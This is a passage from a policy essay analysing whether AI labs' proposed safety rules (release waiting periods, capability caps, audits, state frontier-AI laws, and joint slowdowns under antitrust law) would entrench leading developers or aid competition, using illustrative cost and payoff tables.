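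Anthropic's own pledge is closer to a moving threshold. It covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). If "the frontier" means the best model in the industry, a new Anthropic model that only matched a competitor's would not have to wait. A law with this wording would burden the leader and spare everyone else, which is the opposite of what Anthropic's critics fear.

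The burden would be small in any case, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If the new model makes research 10% faster, a 60-day wait loses the company five or six days, since it could have done the same work in about 55 days with the new model. If the new model makes research 50% faster, the company loses 20 days.

These losses add up over many generations of models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland expects a 60-to-90-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from versions of the same AI Futures Project model, so they do not confirm each other. Lifland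 also generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement. If it applied only to large ones, a company could avoid much of the delay by improving its models in small steps.

Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait almost too inadequate to discuss. Its inadequacy is partly reassuring on the economic question, because a wait that barely slows anyone cannot protect the leader much from competition. It could still matter if it applied only to the leader, since a four-month delay is about as long as the leads Amodei describes.

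An agency's power to lengthen the wait would affect competition more than the initial number of days. The choice between a fixed and a moving threshold might make a difference of a few weeks if the wait were 60 days, but it could decide which company had the best model if the wait were a year, so developers would have a strong reason to lobby the agency. Companies at the edge of "near the frontier" would also have a strong reason to lobby, because they could shorten their wait by persuading the agency that they were further behind.

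### What a company that is behind might want

In November OpenAI proposed something closer to a cap. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested evaluating models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, describes perplexity as a shared measure for setting limits. Developers would agree on a level and not go beyond it until they could monitor their models well enough.

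Pachocki published OpenAI's own record of prediction scores, where lower is better. The score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics at around 0.76. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Critics suspected OpenAI of using a common limit to buy time, according to *OpenAI又想叫暂停* ("OpenAI wants to call a pause again") (苏, 2026).

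A company that is behind would like a cap at the leader's level or a speed limit that binds only the leader, because either would give it time to catch up. It would usually dislike a freeze, which would keep it behind. Critics can reasonably suspect Anthropic of wanting to preserve a lead and OpenAI of wanting to erase one, but if both companies want the same rule, the critics cannot be right about both. The suspicion about OpenAI also depends on details its critics didn't have. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company left the exact threshold open, and a limit that no developer has reached yet would give OpenAI no time to catch up until the leader reached it.

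The choice of measure could matter as much as the level of the cap. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki that each company tests its models on its own private code, so their scores are not comparable. A company whose code was easier to predict would hit a common limit sooner, even if its model were no better. Kaplan also warned that companies would respond to a cap on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same pretraining score but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A cap on perplexity would therefore burden the company with the best pretraining, but not one that was better at later stages of training.

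Both companies want limits that developers can exceed if they show that their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for raising the limits as safeguards improve. Amodei now prefers such capability thresholds to a cap on the computing power that companies use for research, while Lifland prefers the cap.

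Leicht calls such limits "safety gates", and they can widen a lead. Suppose there is a gate at 100, and every company needs two months to pass it. After a year the leader is at 120 and the rival at 108, so the gap is still 12 points. But if the rival needs eight months because its safety research is weaker, it is still waiting at 100 when the year ends, and the gap is 20. A leader confident in its own safety work should like this rule best of all those considered so far. The rule would also reward any rival that became better at safety, which is presumably its purpose.

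All this depends on someone enforcing the limit. In a second newsletter on Amodei's plan, Parekh notes that Amodei wants a government agency that can stop a training run, while OpenAI names no enforcer. If each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, only the cautious ones will stop at the limit, and they will bear the burden alone, as OpenAI did in September.

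## Testing, licensing and audit duties, and who is exempt

Most AI safety laws, and most proposals from AI companies, require developers to take certain steps when they train or release a model, such as letting outsiders test it or reporting accidents to the government. They do not limit how capable a model may become. Large companies can usually afford these steps more easily than small ones, so legislators have exempted small companies from many of them.

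Amodei and his critics argued about such rules in August 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said this. Sacks again accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. He said it was using fear of AI to win strict rules that only it could easily obey, and that these would eliminate start-ups and open-source models as competitors.

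Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies down "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He pointed out that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or covered only the most advanced models. Sacks answered that any AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licenses in the US, and that models would sit in long queues for approval.

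Both men were making claims about what the rules would do, and the texts of the rules are public.

### What each duty costs

The proposals in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, concern four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A developer would have to publish a safety plan, a risk report at least every six months, and a description of each significantly more capable model it released. It would also have to report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days, and have at least one independent evaluator read the unredacted reports, examine the most capable models and publish a review.

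The government could also block a release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the framework, Amodei compares this power to the Federal Aviation Administration's control over aircraft. The framework offers several versions of it. In the strongest, an agency could bar a developer from releasing more models until it corrected a violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. In a weaker version, the agency would have to ask a court. Violations include failing to file a report and releasing a model that the evaluator finds to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. By contrast, President Trump's executive order on AI called only for voluntary government access to models before release, according to Quartz.

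| Duty | Main kind of cost | Does the leader already do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and risk reports | Fixed | Yes |
| Outside testing before release | Fixed for each model, plus delay | Partly |
| Government power to block a release | Delay and uncertainty | No |
| Yearly audit | Fixed | Partly, through the evaluators it has promised to admit |
| Embedded evaluators | Fixed, plus a risk to trade secrets | Promised in September 2026 |
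| Security of model weights | Mostly fixed | Probably, to protect its own product |
| Incident reports | Small, growing somewhat with use | California law already requires them |

Almost none of these costs grow with use, so they would barely raise the price of answering a query. Like other fixed costs, they would benefit the leader mainly if they kept a competitor out of the market.

The June framework gives evaluators documents, access to models and answers to their questions. It does not include the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed in September, who would have continuing access much like an employee's. If a company paid for ten of them at $500,000 each per year, it would spend $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and about 1% for one earning $510 million.

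But the leader has more to lose if an evaluator reveals confidential information. Competitors would be eager to hire someone who had watched the best model being trained, and that person would find it hard not to use what they had learned. The framework would forbid evaluators to disclose confidential information and suggests a cooling-off period after they leave. If those safeguards failed, embedded evaluators could harm the leader far more than its rivals, although the rivals would find the salaries harder to afford.

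### Scarce auditors and long queues

A small developer may also have trouble finding an auditor. OpenAI's proposals, which are similar to Anthropic's and were published eight days earlier, would require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a pool of qualified auditors barely exists. An earlier draft of California's law delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to give the industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no audit requirement.

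This could work like the higher wages in the coal mines. If a few rich companies compete for the same auditors, the price of an audit goes up for everybody, which hurts newcomers most. A leading company might even sign long contracts with the best auditors. Khan suggests that government employees could do the audits instead, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess. Anthropic's framework also allows for government evaluators and for random assignment of evaluators, which would make it hard for a leading company to corner the supply.

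Sacks's queue is a more serious concern, because a few months can decide which company has the best model. In the illustration, the leader's model scores 100, the rival's scores 88 and both gain 2 points a month. If testing takes two months for everyone, the models on sale score 96 and 84. Customers get worse models, but the gap is still 12 points. If the agency knows the leader well and tests its models in one month but takes three for the rival's, the gap grows to 16. If the rival is exempt and the leader's test takes two months, the gap falls to 8.

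So a queue protects the leader only if the leader gets through it faster, which could easily happen. A company filing its first application has nobody on staff who knows what the agency wants, and it may have no older model to sell while it waits.

OpenAI's proposal would limit the delay. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI-testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release. It could not block them, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan objects that the requirement would then be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests giving the agency a short extension instead. Leading developers already voluntarily let CAISI test models before release, so the main change for them would be that testing became mandatory.

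A better-funded agency would shorten the queue without weakening the test. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks hiring is the harder problem, because the agency would need the same experts as the companies and could not match their pay.

### Who the state laws cover

Three states have already passed laws that resemble the less demanding parts of Anthropic's framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of California's law in a database of AI legislation, sets out two tiers of duties. The first applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). These developers must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents, and they must not make misleading statements about catastrophic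 risk or punish employees who report dangers.

The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The developer must then publish a safety plan and follow it, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from models it uses internally. Because the law counts affiliates' revenue, Google DeepMind could not avoid these duties by excluding Google's.

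The law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to these large developers. A small developer that failed to publish its short report would break the law, but the state could not fine it under that provision.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and also exempts in-state universities doing academic research (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 uses them too and is the first of the three laws to require a yearly outside audit. The auditor must know frontier AI safety, have no financial interest in the company, and be paid the same whatever the result.

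| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect January 2027 | Takes effect January 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 | Proposal |
| Computing power | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
| Size needed for the heavier duties | Over $500 million gross revenue | Same | Same | Over $500 million AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
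| Duties on smaller developers above the computing line | Short report, incident reports | Same | Same | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside review | Not required | Not required | Yearly audit | Regular independent evaluation |
| Largest penalty for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Rises with global revenue |

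A company that sells its models nationwide has to meet the strictest state's requirement on each point. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws amount to a national standard. The laws are similar enough that a company can write one safety plan for all three, which helps a small legal department more than a large one.

New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a license. In both states, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement mainly lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing it is closer to registering a business than to passing a safety test. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers must register by 1 January 2027.

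The fee could matter if the regulator grew. New York's law divides the office's costs "in pro rata shares" but doesn't define the proportion. If five companies split a $5 million budget equally, each would pay $1 million, which might be trivial for the larger four but perhaps not for the smallest. Dividing the budget in proportion to revenue would avoid this. For now the cost is probably small, since the office had only just made its first full-time hire in September, as Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

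New York originally counted a developer as large once it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses. The original law also covered smaller models distilled from frontier ones if the computing cost more than $5 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the legislature replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Both changes help a new company that spends heavily before it earns much. If the aim had been to protect the leading companies from cheap imitators, the original law would have done that better.

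### The firm just over the line

Suppose the heavier duties, including an audit, cost a company $10 million a year and the lighter ones cost $200,000. The four companies in the table have the same compliance staff and pay the same prices for audits. They differ only in revenue and model size.

| Company | Annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $50 billion | $10 million | 0.02% |
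| Just over the line | $510 million | $10 million | 1.96% |
| Just under the line | $490 million | $200,000 | 0.04% |
| Under the line, with a model below 10²⁶ operations | $490 million | None | 0% |

A company with revenue just over $500 million pays 98 times as large a share of its revenue to comply as the leading company does. A start-up pays nothing until it trains a very large model, and little until its revenue passes $500 million, when it takes on the full cost all at once.

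The jump could discourage a company from growing. If its revenue rose from $490 million to $510 million, it would spend another $9.8 million on compliance. Unless it kept at least 49 cents of each extra dollar after its other costs, growing would reduce its profit. It might delay signing a contract from December to January to keep the year's revenue under the threshold.

This effect is probably modest for a company that is growing fast. The state laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer that first passed the revenue threshold in 2027 would take on the heavier duties in 2028. If its revenue had doubled by then, $10 million would be about 1% of it. The effect would be larger for a company whose revenue stayed near the threshold for years.

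The assumed cost is also small compared with the cost of a frontier model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts that at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A company that can pay $300 million for a model will rarely abandon it because of another $10 million. But if the duties cost $50 million a year, the company just over the threshold would spend almost 10% of its revenue on them, while the leader would spend 0.1%.

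Badly written rules could raise the cost. Amodei warns in a footnote that if safety requirements are a fixed list, those that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the effort. He says this has happened more than once with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. Anthropic could rewrite those rules, which it couldn't do with a statute. A leading company can also pay for the wasted work more easily than a company with $510 million.

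The maximum penalties are also harder on smaller companies. A $1 million fine is about ten minutes' revenue for the leading company and 17 hours' for one just above the exemption threshold. Anthropic's framework would remove this advantage for large companies by making fines rise with global revenue, a provision that a company trying to limit competition would have had no reason to include.

### Checking Amodei's reply

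Amodei is right about companies well below the thresholds. The framework exempts a developer completely if it has less than $500 million in AI revenue and spends less than $1 billion a year on research and development, however large its models are. The exemption gives such a company little financial advantage over the leader, because a $10 million cost is tiny for a company whose annualized revenue, Kahn reports, had reached $65 billion. The bigger advantage is time, since an exempt company can release a model the day it is finished, while the leader waits for tests.

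The power to block a release would probably also affect the leader first, since its models are the first to reach dangerous capabilities. A rival that later reached the same level might have to wait longer if its safety work was weaker, as with Leicht's safety gates. To prevent favoritism, the framework suggests requiring the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, but leaves that choice to legislators.

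Amodei's reply is less convincing for companies close to becoming serious competitors. A new developer might have raised several billion dollars and spend $1.2 billion a year on research, but have nothing to sell yet. The state laws would give it only the light duties, because it has no revenue. Anthropic's framework would give it every duty that Anthropic has. This makes sense for safety, because a model can be dangerous before it makes money. The company could also afford it, because $10 million is less than 1% of its research budget. But it is the kind of smaller competitor that Amodei says the proposals help.

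The framework also applies to models that are not among the most advanced. California's first attempt to regulate frontier models was SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that its threshold of 10²⁶ operations was a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Anthropic's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers models that were well behind the frontier by 2026, but only if a large company makes them. A large company with a mediocre model would be exempt from the state laws but fully subject to Anthropic's framework.

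The same duty can also cost Anthropic less than another company of the same size. The California and New York legislatures both stated that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, but not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information. A law that requires such plans mostly adds work for the companies that were doing less. The exemptions don't remove this advantage for Anthropic over other large companies.

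Sacks's version has bigger problems. Anthropic is probably not the only company that could easily comply. OpenAI has made the same promise about embedded evaluators and has itself proposed yearly audits and federal testing, and Google has far more money than either duty would require. The rules also would not directly affect most start-ups. His argument would be much stronger if it focused on the handful of companies approaching the threshold.

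Kahn defends AI regulation by comparing it with restaurant regulation. Big chains probably find safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, Kahn argues, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off for having the rules. The public benefit is a fair point, but the number of restaurants is weak evidence that AI would stay competitive, because there are far fewer frontier developers. Diners would hardly notice if food inspections closed one restaurant in twenty, whereas testing rules that kept out a single frontier developer could cost the market a fifth of its serious competitors.

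### Start-ups that are exempt on paper

Amodei made a similar case for the exemptions in a January 2026 essay. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, replied that start-ups dispute whether the revenue exemptions spare them. Frazier gives no figures, but recommends judging the laws by AI companies' experience rather than by what the bills promise.

A start-up below the threshold is exempt from the heavier duties, but they could still hurt it through its customers. A bank that buys AI from a large developer will get a published safety plan and an audit report, and may ask every other supplier for the same. The start-up would then have to pay for a voluntary audit or lose the sale. Something similar happened after Europe's privacy law, when websites kept Google and dropped smaller vendors.

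Government contracts could have the same effect. Khan says OpenAI's proposals include a "procurement gate". If federal agencies could buy only models that had passed an evaluation, an exempt developer would still need to have its model evaluated to sell to them.

Investors may also account for the cost of audits and tests before a start-up has to pay it. Khan compares these requirements to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches when it tries to join the frontier. An investor who expects the start-up to get there will subtract the toll from the company's value today. A toll of $10 million a year would barely change the price of a company that hopes to earn billions. An unpredictable six-month delay before its first major release would worry investors much more.

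These explanations are plausible, but they rest mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the other two have not taken effect. Evidence for the complaint would include fewer companies training models just above 10²⁶ operations, or start-ups buying audits that no law requires. A general dislike of paperwork would not support it, because companies of every size share that dislike.

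### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators should mostly stop using model size to decide who is covered. They propose covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The rules would apply to the company's work as a whole, including its security and its internal use of models.

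They argue in part that the computing power used in training has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Shortly after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which performs better when it has more time to reason before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, yet was almost certainly too small for the bill to cover. Training figures don't measure the danger that comes from running a model for longer or running hundreds of small models together.

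A developer's use of computing power is also difficult to measure. Many training runs fail partway and restart, and it is unclear whether the lost work counts. It is also unclear whether to count the computing used when one model writes training material for another. If two states count these differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. Companies would have a reason to keep their training just under the threshold, and regulators would have to inspect them closely to detect this.

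A company-based rule helps competition mainly because it does not gradually catch smaller firms. Computing power gets cheaper over time, so a fixed compute limit that only the largest companies reach today will eventually cover modest ones. Spending $1 billion a year will remain a sign of a large company for much longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a rule to reduce the pressure toward a concentrated market.

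The state laws already provide much of this benefit, because the heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both the model test and the revenue test. As computing became cheaper, only the light duties would spread to smaller firms. Revenue also shows a company's ability to pay better than research spending does, though research spending is a better sign of what the company may be about to build.

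A company might try to avoid these duties by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts already deal with this tactic in banking and labor law, and that there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious. The state laws address it by combining the revenue of companies under common control.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find another objection more troubling. If cheap models became able to help someone build a biological weapon, a rule for large companies would miss many of the developers whose models posed that risk. They admit they have no very good answer. California's legislature acknowledged the same gap, stating that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

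That later law could help the leaders more than anything now in force. The exempt developers include the cheap imitators, which a fixed cost would hurt most. A leader that wanted protection would therefore gain more from lowering the threshold than from making its own duties heavier.

In its framework, Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may become sensible as dangerous models get cheaper to train, and proposes that an agency review the criteria every year. If the agency replaced only the computing test, small developers would still be exempt because of their low revenue and spending. If it also dropped the revenue and spending tests, Amodei could no longer say that the proposals favor smaller competitors. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the state's definitions by 1 January 2027.

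## An agreement among the leading labs to slow down together

Frontier developers could also slow down by agreement, as Amodei proposed in the second of his three steps. Raising rivals' costs works by hurting a competitor, but a joint slowdown can make every participant richer without hurting a competitor, because each spends less on the race. Their customers lose out because they wait longer for better models. The agreement would work much like a cartel, except that most cartels limit how much their members sell, while this one would limit how fast they improve their products.

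### What two labs gain by slowing down

Suppose two equally good labs share a market in which customers spend 200 a year. A lab can race, which costs 80 a year, or go slowly, which costs 30. If both choose the same speed, they split the sales equally. If only one races, it has the better model and takes 160 of the 200.

| | Lab B races | Lab B goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A races | A earns 20, B earns 20 | A earns 80, B earns 10 |
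| Lab A goes slowly | A earns 10, B earns 80 | A earns 70, B earns 70 |

Lab A earns 10 more by racing, whatever lab B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and earn 20 each, although they would earn 70 each if both went slowly. Customers might spend less if models improved more slowly, but each lab's sales could drop from 100 to 50 before the agreement stopped being more profitable than racing.

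The table leaves out the risk of accidents. Suppose each lab that races creates a risk that costs each of the two labs an average of 5 a year. Two racing labs then earn 10 each, while a lab that races alone earns 75. A lab still earns more by racing alone than the 70 it would earn if both slowed down, but each lab's gain from slowing down together rises from 50 to 60. Labs that fear an accident and labs that only want to save money would therefore sign the same agreement.

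Either lab could also cheat. A lab that secretly raced for a year would earn an extra 10, but once the other found out and started racing again, the cheat would earn 50 less every year. The threat of that loss is usually enough to keep a cartel together if its members catch cheats quickly. It may not be enough in AI, because a year of secret self-improvement could give the cheat a lead that nobody could close. The labs would need a way to check on each other, such as the embedded evaluators Amodei wants, which would be just as useful to a cartel.

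### The lab that stays outside

A third developer might be too far behind to sell anything while the two leading labs race. If the labs slow down and it doesn't, it catches up and takes 120 of the 200 in sales. Each lab is left with 40 in sales and earns 10, half of what it earned by racing. In this example, the labs earn less under the agreement than by racing once the third developer takes more than half the market.

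The two labs therefore have a strong reason to want a law that binds everyone to the limit. If the law keeps the outsider at its current level, they each earn 70 again, so the law is worth 60 a year to each of them. The outsider loses all its sales, and the slowdown becomes a case of raising rivals' costs.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join an "AI OPEC", a reference to the oil exporters' cartel, according to Hoffman (2026) in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) suggests that Chinese developers will stay outside such an agreement too. An American law could bind Meta, but it could not stop a Chinese company from training models in China.

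Labs that cared only about safety would also want to bind the outsider, whose model could become as dangerous as theirs, but they should be content with a cap that let it catch up. Labs that wanted to protect their sales would insist on a freeze, which would keep it behind. Asking for a freeze is therefore better evidence of a cartel than wanting a binding rule.

### Why antitrust law may forbid it

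Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm. But courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output "per se", without considering any justification. A joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might well condemn it per se.

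Good intentions may not protect the labs from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. Still, a company counting on that leniency would risk years of litigation, and a company that loses an antitrust suit pays three times the damage it caused.

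The suspicion has a precedent in 1969, when the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp argues in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026) that competitors would choose the most profitable pace of innovation, which would almost certainly be much slower than the best one. He is probably right that they would choose the most profitable pace, but it is less clear that this pace would be too slow. Without an agreement, each lab ignores most of the harm its racing might do to other people, so the race may be much too fast.

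The legal risk of a joint pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, according to Felstead. A formal contract between the companies is the riskiest version, while separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend. The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

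On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI arm and Google, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief said the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk and went ahead.

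The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* it has little need to. Its weakness is that the companies' public statements endorse an aim without setting a speed or a date. The several weeks of joint work are more damaging to the companies, unless they spent that time on something like shared tests.

### Why asking for a law is safer

The same companies could jointly ask Congress to slow down the whole industry with very little antitrust risk. Under the Supreme Court's Noerr-Pennington doctrine, competitors may generally lobby together for a law even if their aim is to hurt a rival.

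In *Noerr* (1961), railroads paid for a publicity campaign to turn the public and lawmakers against truckers. Some of the material appeared to come from independent groups, which would make it an example of Yandle's covert form. The Court held that the campaign did not violate the Sherman Act. In *Pennington* (1965), the case about higher wages in the coal mines, the large companies and the union also lobbied the Secretary of Labor for a higher minimum wage at firms selling coal to a federal power agency. Small mines could not easily pay that wage. The Court held that such lobbying was legal even if its purpose was to eliminate competition.

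The protection does not cover a sham, such as a series of baseless lawsuits filed just to tie up a competitor. It also does not always cover attempts to influence a private body whose rules governments tend to copy. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to vote down plastic pipe. Many states routinely adopted the association's code, but the Court still refused to treat the vote as lobbying.

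Competitors also cannot use an illegal agreement to pressure the government. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. By the same reasoning, AI companies may ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development, but they would not be protected from antitrust liability if they slowed down together to make Congress act.

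If Congress ordered developers to stop at some level of capability, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, Felstead points out, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. This gives the companies a second reason to prefer a binding rule. They risk heavy damages if they agree to limit only themselves, but persuading Congress to limit everyone, including rivals who object, carries almost no legal risk. Critics who treat the request for a law as a sign that the companies want to shut out competitors should consider that any cautious lawyer would recommend it.

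### The Banks and Schiff bill

Congress could instead make a voluntary slowdown legal. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would do this. Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presents it as a way to fight distillation by foreign adversaries and other security threats, but the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is much broader.

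The bill contains two exemptions from antitrust law. The first lets companies and other organizations share information or assistance on AI security risks. The second lets them agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. The security risks include foreign theft of models, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI self-improvement that could lead to any of these.

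Companies that want to slow down together must first send the Justice Department a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they don't need approval. The notice stays secret, and the government may use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, which means that any other purposes played at most an insubstantial part.

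This makes the exemption depend on motive, which is the hardest thing to establish. Slowing down saves each lab in the table 50 a year. A court would have to decide whether that saving was one of the lab's purposes or just a side effect, and the lab would behave the same way in either case. The government can also stop a slowdown by showing that it would probably increase AI security risks overall. But if the companies prove their purpose, the government cannot stop the slowdown merely because it harms competition.

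The bill explicitly excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts from the information-sharing exemption, but it has no such clause for slowdowns. An agreement on prices would not qualify, since the slowdown exemption covers only delays and limits. Dividing up a market is harder to rule out. One lab could delay its programming model while another delayed its video model, each citing a security risk, and both would face less competition in the business they kept. They would still have to prove their purpose in court, but an explicit ban would be safer.

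The bill would allow the two labs in the example to slow down, but it would not restrict labs outside the agreement, so the third could carry on and take their customers.

### Whether the labs need an exemption

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues for new legal protection for labs that cooperate on safety. Labs could test each other's models, share accident reports, share computing power for safety work, or agree to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Even if most of this is legal, the possibility of an antitrust case can discourage labs from doing it. Felstead suggests protections modeled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing, or clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies. The agencies have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration and, in February 2026, asked for public comment on new ones,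 according to a submission from the Mercatus Center.

Amodei's claim is narrower. He calls "some forms of coordination" legally challenging, which implies that others are not. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller agrees at least that the companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he writes that several existing routes offer some protection.

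Others doubt the companies' good faith. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and argues for giving safety talks a proper structure until Washington has better leadership. The law professor Zephyr Teachout complains in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the companies want immunity from collusion laws, a regulator of their own and freedom from state laws. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

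Ferguson is right to focus on the combination. An exemption alone leaves outsiders free to compete, so it doesn't really fit the phrase "moat-digging", which Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes to the Trump administration. The companies would be digging a moat if they used the exemption to agree on a limit that suits them and then asked the government to impose it on everyone else.

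Hovenkamp's alternative is a standard-setting organization, in which companies, independent experts and perhaps governments decide what a safe product must do. About 600 private ones operate in the United States, writing standards for products ranging from building materials to medical devices. Courts judge them by the rule of reason. Members may agree not to sell a product that fails the standard, and insurers may refuse to cover it. Generally, a company that objects has to show that the organization treated it worse than its competitors or that the process was plainly unreasonable.

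This would work well for common tests and security rules. It is less suited to a speed limit, because a standard defines which models are safe enough to sell, while a speed limit also holds back models that nobody has shown to be unsafe. Established companies can also use a standards vote to keep out a cheaper product, as the steel-pipe makers did.

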